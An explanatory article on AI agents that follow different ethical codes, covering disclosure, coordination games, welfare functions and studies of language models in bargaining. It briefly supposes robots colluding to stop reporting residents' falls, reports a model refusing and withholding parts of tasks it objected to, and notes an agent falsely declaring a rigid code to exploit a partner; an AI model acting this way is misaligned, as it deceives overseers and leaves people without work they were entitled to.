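# AI agents with different ethical codes: disclosing and reconciling their differences

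## What it means for two AI agents to follow different ethical codes

An AI agent is a program or robot that pursues a goal with some independence. It observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Several agents that share an environment and react to one another form a multi-agent system. Warehouses, parcel networks and stock exchanges already run on such systems, and their agents may come from different makers.

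An agent's ethical code is the set of values, rules and priorities by which it judges its options. Its makers may have written the code in a document, programmed it as explicit rules, or let it form during training. An agent discloses its code when it gives another agent full or partial information about it. The statement it provides is called its declaration, which can be incomplete or false. Disclosure matters because two agents can each act well by their own code and together produce a result that is acceptable under neither.

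### The garden door

In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019), Nallur and Collier mention a home for the elderly where robots with different roles look after the same residents. They observe that most work on machine ethics is about one machine interacting with one person. When there are several machines, the group's behavior may be unacceptable even if each machine acts morally.

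In a hypothetical case, a robot from one maker controls the garden door on a ward, and a robot from another maker walks with residents. A resident who is unsteady on her feet asks to go out at dusk. The door robot judges that the air will do her good and opens the door, expecting the walking robot to go with her. The walking robot's code forbids taking anyone off the ward without a nurse's approval, so it leaves to find the nurse, and the resident goes out alone. Neither robot has malfunctioned, but both codes rank this outcome below an evening indoors with company. The door robot's code ranks an escorted walk highest, while the walking robot's code ranks the evening indoors highest.

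The door robot here is a utilitarian agent, which means it judges an act by the total good and harm it expects to result. Suppose a walk is worth 10 points to the resident, a fall is worth −100, and the chance of a fall is 2 per cent with an escort and 20 per cent without. An escorted walk is then worth 10 − 2 = 8, a solitary one 10 − 20 = −10, and staying in 0. If the door robot assigns probability *p* to the walking robot escorting the resident, opening the door is worth 8*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 5/9. The act it judges right therefore depends on a guess about the other agent's code. If it learns of the nurse rule, *p* falls to nearly zero and it keeps the door shut.

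The walking robot is rule-based, or deontological, meaning that it chooses its actions by checking what its rules permit, require or forbid. The arithmetic above doesn't affect its decision. Its behavior is therefore easy to predict only for someone who knows its rules. Two rule-based agents can also disagree. The same kind of robot would go out into the garden if its nurse rule were replaced with a duty to respect a competent resident's wishes.

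A virtue-based agent asks what a kind, honest and prudent carer would do, and acts from dispositions instead of adding up outcomes or following a list of rules. It might talk with the resident, find out why she wants to go outside, and then either go with her or persuade her to stay in. There are few working examples. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites one by Stenseke, in which artificial virtuous agents share a resource in a simulation and develop their dispositions through experience, with reward tied to flourishing. Such an agent would probably be the hardest of these to describe to a partner in advance, because much of its ethical code consists of habits that nobody wrote down.

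### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by how closely the agents' objectives match and whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate.

Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" to mean a failure among agents that have the same objective, which requires them to rank every outcome identically. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not qualify. Agents that do qualify can still fail easily. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI, on American driving conventions, which have drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull left. Copies without this fine-tuning failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40. The models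 are old and the sample is small, but the mechanism does not depend on either. Each convention works when everybody follows it, but drivers who follow different conventions can block the ambulance.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict, among agents whose objectives overlap but are not identical, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted, typically secret and harmful to a third party. The standard example is pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high. Two robots on the ward would be colluding if they both stopped reporting falls because the omission made both makers' records look better.

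Under this scheme, the garden door is a case of conflict because the two codes rank the outcomes differently, but that is an odd label for two robots that were both trying to look after the same woman. For agents with different ethical codes, it is more useful to define miscoordination more broadly, as any joint outcome that every party finds worse than another available one, reached because their choices do not fit together. Parties have a conflict of aims when they rank the good joint outcomes differently, sometimes because they disagree about which principle should decide among them. This is a separate problem from miscoordination, but the two can occur together, as they do on the ward.

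Distinguishing miscoordination from conflict matters for disclosure. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents that share all their preferences and can communicate can coordinate easily. One announces what it will do and the rest follow, since none of them gains by lying or deviating. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination in their strict sense to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They make no such forecast for conflict, where more capable agents may pursue their differing aims more effectively and end up worse off.

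### How far deployed models differ

This is already a concern because the agents now in use differ in their codes. Many of them run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can follow instructions and operate other software. The makers of these models increasingly write down the code they intend them to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models.

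Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had extracted from real conversations with Claude. For each pair, language models wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values, then variants in which the user strongly favours one of them. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. After filtering, more than 410,000 requests remained.

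Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For every request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against the value in question) to 6 (strongly for it), and an automated step placed the actual answers on that scale. The disagreement score for a request is the standard deviation of the models' positions, taken on whichever of the two values divides them more:

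D = max(SD on value 1, SD on value 2)

A score of 1.5, the cut-off for high disagreement, means that at least two models are 3 or more points apart. Three points is the distance between firmly supporting a value and being neutral about it.

In a varied subset of about 300,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The requests were written to make the models disagree, so these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would notice a difference. The differences between makers are more informative. In the contested cases, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models expressed efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok expressed emotional depth and critical thinking. For some values, such as business effectiveness,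 knowing a model's maker was little help in predicting how often it expressed them, although individual models still differed by a factor of up to 4.5. Claude 4 Opus, one of the models compared, also labelled the values, which is a reason for caution about these results.

The same study found that models can read the same written code differently. Zhang and colleagues gave three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full text of the Model Spec and asked them whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, o3 35.5 per cent and Gemini 36.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for unanimity, was 0.42. In one case, a parent had asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change,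 and the model supplied it. o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehood, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because omitting two well-established theories sacrifices accuracy. Most disclosure schemes would give an agent less information than the full text these judges had.

Models also differ in how they act under pressure. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave identical prompts to one model from each of six developers and had the six judge one another's answers blind. When a prompt told the models to keep value considerations out of their reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 did the task while openly objecting in 17 cases out of 100. When GPT-5 resisted, it more often refused and withheld the content, which it did in 16 cases. The other four models resisted once in total. A partner agent that meets an open objection still gets the work and can see the disagreement, but a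 refusal leaves part of the joint plan undone.

Other 2026 studies measure how closely models follow their own developers' published texts. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent (GPT-4o) to 89 per cent (GPT-5 Thinking), and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 per cent. An OpenAI model graded the responses and the prompts were everyday ones, and Guo and Wolfe advise against relying on the absolute figures. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's document into 205 testable tenets and OpenAI's into 197, then tests models under harsher, multi-turn pressure. An agent's partner needs to know the code the agent acts on, and the published text is an imperfect guide to it.

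However, some evidence suggests that models have similar broad priorities. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models from nine providers make 29,134 choices between acts that touched on care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Authority ranked first for eight models and loyalty for two, while sanctity ranked last for all ten. Differences appear lower in the rankings. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared the ways out of a dilemma that models proposed as advisers. Justice ranked first or second for every model, but cooperation accounted for 21.3 per cent of the values in the proposals of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 6.0 per cent in GPT-5's.

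*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) helps to reconcile the two pictures. Five models judged 100 moral scenarios, and their overall agreement was high, at 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. In quick-answer mode, the five models' majority verdicts matched on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, alpha dropped to 0.08. Some of that drop was inevitable, because Madur selected those scenarios for the models' disagreement. The reported average also implies that in about fifteen of the 21, only one model dissented from the other four. Madur wrote the scenarios without outside validation, so the 21 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to how often models disagree in general. Still, agents from different makers seem likely to agree most of the time and disagree on a minority of hard cases, which a short trial could easily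 miss.

The names of ethical theories don't sort the models neatly either. When Madur's five models were asked to label their own reasoning, they chose "utilitarian" or "deontological" at least three-quarters of the time. Gemini 3 Flash leaned utilitarian, and GPT-5.5 was the most deontological. Switching on extended reasoning changed the label on 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict on only 1 to 9 per cent, so a model can evidently switch theories and still give the same answer.

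### Why not give every agent the same code?

Value pluralism is the main reason to doubt that a single shared code would solve any problems caused by different codes. It holds that there are several basic values, that they can conflict, and that no one scale settles every conflict between them. Ordinary moral judgment fits this view fairly well. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) recounts experimental findings that people respond to both consequences and moral norms in trolley problems, where sacrificing one person would save several. A designer who gives somewhat more weight to consequences or to norms than a competitor does has not obviously made a mistake.

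Agents in different roles may also need different codes. A robot that hands out medicines should probably have strict rules and little discretion, because the harm from a wrong dose may be irreversible, but the same constraints would make a companion robot poor company. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide values into universal ones, those of a nation or industry, and those of a particular organisation, and conclude that no universal framework can meet the ethical requirements of every application. Nallur and Collier add that standards shift over time even within one culture, so a code that suits everyone today would need revising.

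The best reply to the pluralist is that people agree more about particular settings than about moral theory. Nallur and Collier report this argument from Anderson and colleagues, who hold that in most domains it is fairly clear how a robot ought to behave. This is largely true of a care home, where robots should keep residents safe and respect their wishes. But those two instructions conflict at the garden door, and agreement on both does not settle which one either robot should put first.

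Giving AI agents the same written code would not guarantee that they behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 requests on which five OpenAI models diverged strongly, although the same Model Spec applies to all five. It is also unclear who would choose the code. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the US federal government is trying to dictate models' values through executive orders, procurement rules and legal action, while many states have considered or passed their own laws.

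Uniformity in a network of agents is also a risk, according to Hammond and colleagues, because similar systems tend to fail at the same time and in the same way. If every robot on the ward ran the door robot's calculation and overestimated the resident's balance, none of them would fetch the nurse.

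## Finding out whether knowledge of the difference would be enough

At the garden door, disclosing the nurse rule would be enough because only the door robot's decision depends on its partner. The walking robot would go to get the nurse whatever it knew. Disclosure is less reliable when both agents can adjust, because each agent's best choice then depends on how the other responds to the same information.

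*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents in this position. It considers principals who train their agents separately and then release them into a shared environment without agreeing on how the agents should behave, as two companies might do with agents that negotiate contracts. The paper explains why such agents can fail to cooperate even when both are trying to, and tests the explanation on small learning agents.

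### Three kinds of coordination problem

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Stastny and colleagues call a game a coordination problem if it has several equilibria on the Pareto frontier. If players aim for different equilibria, they may reach none of them.

In a pure coordination problem, the players have identical interests in the equilibria. Two robots carrying a table through a double doorway do equally well on the left or the right, as long as they both use the same side. In this case, as Hammond and colleagues observed, a single announcement settles the matter.

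A bargaining problem is a coordination problem in which the players prefer different equilibria. It is symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also attainable. The standard example is Bach or Stravinsky, called Battle of the Sexes in older texts. Two people want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach they get (3, 2), if both choose Stravinsky they get (2, 3), and if they go separately they get nothing. They can solve this by tossing a coin they can both see. Each then expects 2.5, and the total is still 5, the most they can get. Every rule that does not depend on which player is which selects this coin toss, so two agents with different but impartial codes would still agree on it.

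In an asymmetric bargaining problem, swapping the two agents' payoffs in a possible outcome does not always give another possible outcome. Impartial codes can then recommend different outcomes. When they do, the agents have a normative disagreement, meaning they disagree about which principle should be used to choose among mutually beneficial outcomes.

### One game and several fair answers

The asymmetric game that Stastny and colleagues use has the following payoffs, with player 1's listed first.

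| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a constructed example, two robots on the ward each look after one resident. Bach (B) is playing in one room and Stravinsky (S) in another, and neither resident enjoys a concert without the other's company. The first resident loves Bach and quite likes Stravinsky. The second has milder tastes and prefers Stravinsky. Each robot's payoff is the benefit to its resident, and both robots know all the payoffs.

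Trouble can arise even if both robots are impartial. Each may judge the joint outcome by a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for the group as a whole. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs. The egalitarian function uses the worse-off player's payoff. The Nash function multiplies the players' gains over their payoffs if cooperation fails, which are 0 here.

| Welfare function | Both B (4, 1) | Both S (2, 2) | Shared fair coin (3, 1.5) |
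|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian (lower payoff) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Nash (product) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian rule picks B, the egalitarian rule picks S, and the Nash rule picks the coin. No biased coin does better under the Nash rule. If the shared lottery selects B with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*, and their product, 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², peaks at 4.5 when *p* = 1/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain, also picks the coin, since 3 is three-quarters of 4 and 1.5 is three-quarters of 2.

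Welfare functions rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 does slightly better in the second, but no impartial rule would choose it, because swapping the players' payoffs in the first gives (10, 15), which is better for both than (1, 11). An agent that holds out for 11 is just being selfish. The hard cases are those, like the concert, in which a respectable principle supports each choice.

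Two agents can disagree even when they hold the same principle. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules compare one player's payoff with another's, so they need a common unit. If the second robot's maker recorded benefits on a scale three times as large, the two matching outcomes would become (4, 3) and (2, 6). The utilitarian sum would now favour S by 8 to 7, and the egalitarian comparison of lower payoffs would favour B by 3 to 2, although nothing about the residents had changed. Such rescaling does not affect which outcome the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose, which is a practical advantage when agents come from different makers.

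### Why telling the other agent is not enough

Suppose the first robot is utilitarian and the second egalitarian. The first goes to B and the second to S, so both residents sit alone, and the outcome scores 0 under both codes. This is miscoordination because either shared concert would score higher under both codes.

This constructed derivation assumes that the robots disclose their codes before they choose. If neither changes its plan, they mismatch as before. If both give way out of consideration, the first goes to S and the second goes to B, so they mismatch in reverse. The robots now know that they disagree, but not which of them should yield.

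They could try giving way at random. If each does so independently with probability *q*, they meet only when exactly one of them yields:

P(match) = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

This is at most one half, reached at *q* = 1/2. The residents then expect 1.5 and 0.75, less than the 2 and 1 they would get if their own robot always yielded and the other never did. The arrangement is also unstable, because a robot whose partner yields half the time does better for its own resident by standing firm. For robots that care only about their own resident, random yielding is an equilibrium only at *q* = 1/3, where they meet four times in nine.

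The difficulty comes from treating the robots alike. If they yield with different probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, they meet with probability *q*₁(1 − *q*₂) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₁), which equals 1 only when one robot always yields and the other never does. A tie-break rule creates this difference if both agents agree beforehand on whose code prevails, or on how to choose it at random. The rule can be arbitrary, such as letting the robot with the lower serial number decide. Flipping a coin that both can see also works, but flipping two private coins does not. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) uses a shared signal of this kind to stop two self-interested agents from making mismatched choices.

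Some language models run into the same difficulty, not knowing which of them should yield even when each knows its partner about as well as it knows itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play single-round games against each other without communicating, and told each copy only that its counterpart was the same model. They scored the joint result from −1 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best), with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored well above 0 but short of the best result, while Gemma 4 e4B, a small model from Google, scored −0.88. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the lack of any signal to tell the copies apart. Copies that reason alike did much better in games where both had to cooperate or pick the same thing, and several models did worst where the copies had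 to pick different things.

Models sometimes settle on a tie-break that nobody has stated. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran four older open models through 50 rounds of the same game. When the prompt asked for only an action, three of the four coordinated almost perfectly with copies of themselves, and they nearly always chose player A's favourite. That option also came first in the prompt, which may fully explain the choice. When the models reasoned step by step, player B began to press for its own favourite, and coordination got worse in three of the four models and clearly better in the other. An accidental convention is therefore unreliable, particularly between models from different makers. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), which tested models with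 and without messages, likewise found that results in this game varied widely by model and by the language of the prompt.

It is safer for the principals to agree on the rule before either has a firm expectation of what would happen without it. The shared coin is worth 3 to player 1 and 1.5 to player 2. Player 1's principal will refuse it if confident of getting B anyway, which is worth 4, and player 2's principal will refuse it if confident of getting S, which is worth 2. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that even players of this game who can bind themselves jointly may reject every deal if they disagree about what would happen without one.

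One way to do this is to set a default. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) notes that choosing among several mutually beneficial outcomes resembles Battle of the Sexes, and proposes a fallback, such as an equal division of the surplus, if the players reach no explicit agreement. A crude fallback can also lead to poor outcomes. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language-model negotiators requested equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in a suboptimal outcome. The agents could have learned by asking that their projects needed unequal amounts. In the concert game, though, a mediocre rule that both agents follow is still better than a mismatch, because any match is better for both residents than none.

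*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that agents can still need a rule for reconciling their differences even when they can inspect each other completely. In its Scheduling Game, two principals each submit a program to arrange a meeting, and each program can read the other's source code before it picks a slot. The payoffs are (3, 1) for slot 1, (1, 3) for slot 2, (1, 1) for slot 3, and zero for both principals if the programs pick different slots. Each principal thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives way to a stubborn opponent. Given that belief, each does best to submit a program that ignores the other's code and always picks its own principal's favourite slot. Both principals do so, and the meeting never takes place.

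### Training agents apart and letting them meet

Stastny and colleagues tested their account on agents that learn from rewards, in four environments. Two of these have one obvious way to cooperate. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

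The other two environments, a repeated version of the B/S game above and a bargaining version of the Coin Game, are asymmetric bargaining problems. In this version of the Coin Game, a "Cooperation coin" and a "Disagreement coin" appear together. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping onto it at the same time, and only the player of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. Always sharing the Cooperation coin maximises the total payoff but benefits one player more. An egalitarian code therefore allows the disadvantaged player to take a Disagreement coin occasionally without retaliation.

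The experiments used two learning algorithms. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) changes an agent's behavior to raise its own reward, taking into account how the change will affect what the other player learns next. It has no explicit welfare function, although each training run may settle on behavior that fits one. amTFT(w) is a form of tit-for-tat that takes a welfare function w as input. In training, it works out a cooperative plan for both players that maximizes w, and a punishment that minimizes the other player's reward. In play, it follows the cooperative plan, compares the other player's moves with that plan, and punishes for a time if it detects defection.

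The amTFT agents used either the utilitarian function or an inequity-averse one, which is the sum of the payoffs minus a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

Measuring success takes some care, because scoring everyone by the utilitarian function would presuppose the answer to the dispute. Stastny and colleagues instead credit a result with its best showing under any welfare function used in the experiment:

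score = max over w of [w(result) − w(failure)] / [highest possible w − w(failure)]

In the B/S game with the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, both matching outcomes would score 1 and a mismatch would score 0. The measure detects miscoordination well but doesn't show which agent's code prevails, so a pair in which one agent always had to give way would also score 1.

The main comparison is between self-play, in which agents meet partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they meet partners trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play when agents had the same welfare function, and usually fell sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents in the repeated B/S game learned to coordinate with their training partners, but some pairs settled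 on B and others on S, so agents from different pairs failed to match even though nobody had given them different codes.

These agents failed even though they had full knowledge of each other's rewards, so ignorance of those rewards cannot explain the mismatches. Stastny and colleagues assumed this knowledge because the exact form of LOLA needs it during training, and amTFT needs it during both training and play.

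An agent can know its partner's rewards without knowing its partner's ethical code. For example, it may know that S is worth 2 to each player but not that its partner gives priority to the worse-off player. But knowing the partner's code would not have helped an amTFT(w) agent, because it has only one cooperative plan and cannot adopt another.

In the bargaining Coin Game, some amTFT agents made matters worse by punishing partners that followed a different impartial welfare function, because they classified some of those partners' moves as defection. For example, a disadvantaged player that takes a Disagreement coin to even things out appears to a utilitarian partner to be cheating. This did not happen in the repeated B/S game, where neither player can profit from a mismatch and amTFT had no defection to detect. Mistaking a different code for bad faith is probably more dangerous than only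 failing to coordinate, because it leads to retaliation as well as a missed opportunity.

The following table gives the average scores of amTFT agents in the bargaining Coin Game. "Either" marks an agent that accepts both welfare functions.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2: utilitarian only | Player 2: inequity-averse only | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
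| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two codes score 0.12 with one assignment of roles and 0.92 when the roles are swapped. This is probably because conflict arises only if the disadvantaged player wants compensation. A utilitarian in that role never takes the extra coins, so its inequity-averse partner has nothing to punish. Two codes can therefore clash badly or hardly at all depending on which agent holds which role, and an evaluator who tests only one assignment may miss the problem.

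Some of the evidence is weaker than the overall pattern suggests. LOLA produced mostly egalitarian behavior in the bargaining Coin Game. Stastny and colleagues labelled runs "utilitarian" if they were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome, and saw little additional failure between the two groups. They also discarded amTFT runs in the B/S game that were trained on the utilitarian function but learned the egalitarian outcome. Discarding those runs makes sense for a test of what happens when codes differ, but the runs show that a designer who specifies one welfare function may get an agent that follows another.

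### Agents that can switch norms

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose building agents that can follow more than one norm. A norm in their sense has three parts: a way of acting that complies with it, a test for whether someone has deviated, and a response to deviation. In the repeated concert game, for example, one norm is "Both always choose B, and if the other player strays, keep choosing B." A norm-adaptive policy can switch between several norms, depending on what has happened so far.

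Their version, amTFT(𝒲), receives a set 𝒲 of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. It starts with one of them, chosen at random or by preference. If the partner departs from the plan, the agent first checks whether the partner's behavior would make sense under a different welfare function. If it would, the agent does not punish, but draws from its set again and continues with whichever function comes up. It punishes only when it detects defection instead. Checking for a different welfare function first protects a partner with a different code from being treated as a cheat.

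Random yielding, which did so badly in a single encounter, does well when the game repeats. Suppose two agents accept both functions and choose between them at random, choosing again after every mismatch. They match with probability one half each round, so on average they lose one round before their first match, and the chance of five straight mismatches is 1 in 32. In the experiments on the repeated B/S game, coordination failed only when the agents' sets of acceptable welfare functions did not overlap. Otherwise, average payoffs came close to the Pareto frontier.

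The results in the bargaining Coin Game are more mixed. Letting player 2 accept either function raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making both players flexible raised it to 0.91. But 0.69 is below the 0.82 that two utilitarians achieved, so overlapping sets did not remove the whole loss. Lack of overlap also did not always lead to failure, since players without it scored 0.92 in the other seating.

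An agent that accepts either function can be exploited, because it will end up following the inequity-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else. In the B/S game, two such flexible agents would choose each concert about half the time, for average payoffs of roughly (3, 1.5). If player 2's principal replaces its agent with one that insists on S, the payoffs become (2, 2), which helps player 2 and hurts player 1. Player 1's principal has the same incentive, since insisting on B against a flexible partner yields (4, 1). If both principals insist, both get nothing. The choice between a flexible agent and a rigid one is thus a game of Chicken between the principals. A flexible agent's partner can also gain by falsely declaring that its own code is rigid.

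Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off does not depend on the details of their algorithm. Suppose two equilibria are each optimal under one of the two codes, and each agent follows the code that favours its own side. Neither agent can then get more than it would have got under the other's code. Otherwise it could have gained by deviating from the other's equilibrium, which would therefore not be an equilibrium. In the B/S game, the most player 1 can get is 2, and the most player 2 can get is 1. A policy that does better against agents with other codes has to leave equilibrium, which makes it exploitable, even if the agents can exchange messages that both understand. The agents can also get far less than these maximums. In a repeated game, two agents that each respond to any deviation with permanent punishment can end up punishing each other forever.

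*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traces the failures of LOLA and similar algorithms in games like Chicken to a built-in assumption. Each learner acts as though it moves first and its opponent will choose the best response. In the B/S game, player 1 therefore chooses B and player 2 chooses S. The paper's alternative, Welfare Function Search, tries different welfare functions over many episodes and increasingly favours those that have brought higher rewards. It reached more mutually desirable outcomes in self-play and performed competitively against naive learners, which ignore the fact that the other player is learning. A copy of itself and a naive learner are both easier partners than a separately built agent committed to another ethical code.

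DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution to the exploitability problem for programs that can read each other. Each program has a default action. If the defaults would clash, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, which it can tailor to the other program. A selection rule then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap between the sets, or the defaults stand if there is no overlap. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a principal loses nothing by accepting outcomes up to the point where every player gets at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome.

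In the Scheduling Game, that point is slot 3, which is a poor time for a meeting but better than missing it. In the B/S game with lotteries allowed, it is again 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Two renegotiating agents can expect at least the best outcome that two agents with rigid codes could hope for.

Principals must be certain that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. The programs must also read each other exactly, which is a demanding requirement for agents built on neural networks, and they need a common selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule is a pure coordination problem, because a principal can adjust its acceptable set to get the same result under either rule. They also show that no higher floor is possible in general. A wider range of options can help, though. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found guaranteed improvements much more often in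 randomly generated games when players could pay each other.

Another line of work limits the damage when agreement fails. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that threats will target that goal instead of something the principal cares about. For example, the agent might object as much to an opponent burning its own money as to the opponent spending that money to hurt the principal. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of getting language-model agents to respond equally to both threats in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Fine-tuning and scaffolding (adding steps and software around the model) worked better than simple prompting.

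All of this assumes that the agents disagree about welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that agents may instead disagree about the facts. Two utilitarian robots with different estimates of a resident's risk of falling would declare the same code and still choose differently.

### Checks to make before relying on disclosure

A designer can write down the joint outcomes that two agents might reach, score each one by both codes, and then apply these checks:

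- Disclosure is enough if both codes put the same joint outcome first and the agents can act on what they learn. It is also enough if only one agent's choice depends on the other's, as at the garden door.
- If the codes put different outcomes first, but each ranks the other's choice above a mismatch, the agents need a tie-break rule as well. They must have it in advance if they get only one attempt or, as Hammond and colleagues point out about split-second decisions, have no time to talk.
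- If the agents meet repeatedly and mismatches are cheap, switching at random between acceptable codes can replace the tie-break rule. At least one code must be acceptable to both.
- Disclosure cannot help if both agents will stick to incompatible choices whatever they learn, or if no outcome is acceptable under both codes. It can do harm if one agent is flexible and the other would use that knowledge to hold out for more.

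## How mixed groups of agents behave when nobody declares a code

Agents that never declare an ethical code still reveal part of it through their actions, which their partners can observe. Disclosure is useful only for what it adds to these observations, so the baseline for judging it is a group of agents that interact without disclosing their different codes. Researchers first studied such groups with simple learning programs, and more recently with language models.

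### Simple learners with different moral rewards

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) is an earlier study of pairs of simple agents that learn by reinforcement, trying moves and coming to prefer those that bring more reward. Each pair repeatedly plays one of three games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, both players benefit only if someone bears a cost, and each would rather leave it to the other. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can settle for a hare alone.

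Each agent's morality is defined by its reward. A selfish agent's reward is its own payoff in the game. A moral agent's reward depends either on consequences or on compliance with a norm, and it expresses either a society's standards or an inner virtue. Some agents pursue a mixture of virtues. Tennant and colleagues examined which kinds of morality led to cooperation, mutual defection or exploitation, where one player cooperates and the other takes advantage of it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this work and a sequel with language models as showing that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may also make an agent easier for self-interested partners to exploit.

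A constructed example shows where the exploitation comes from. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. A selfish agent that considers only the current round always defects. A utilitarian agent counts both players' payoffs. Cooperating raises their total from 4 to 6 with a cooperator and from 2 to 4 with a defector, so the agent cooperates with everyone. The table gives the payoffs for the utilitarian code and three others, with the moral agent's payoff first.

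| Moral agent's reward | With a steady defector | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: the sum of the payoffs | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Kind: a point for every cooperative move | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Equality-minded: a point whenever payoffs are equal | 1, 1 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |
| Rule-based: a penalty for defecting on a partner that has just cooperated | 0, 4 or 1, 1 | 3, 3 if both start by cooperating |

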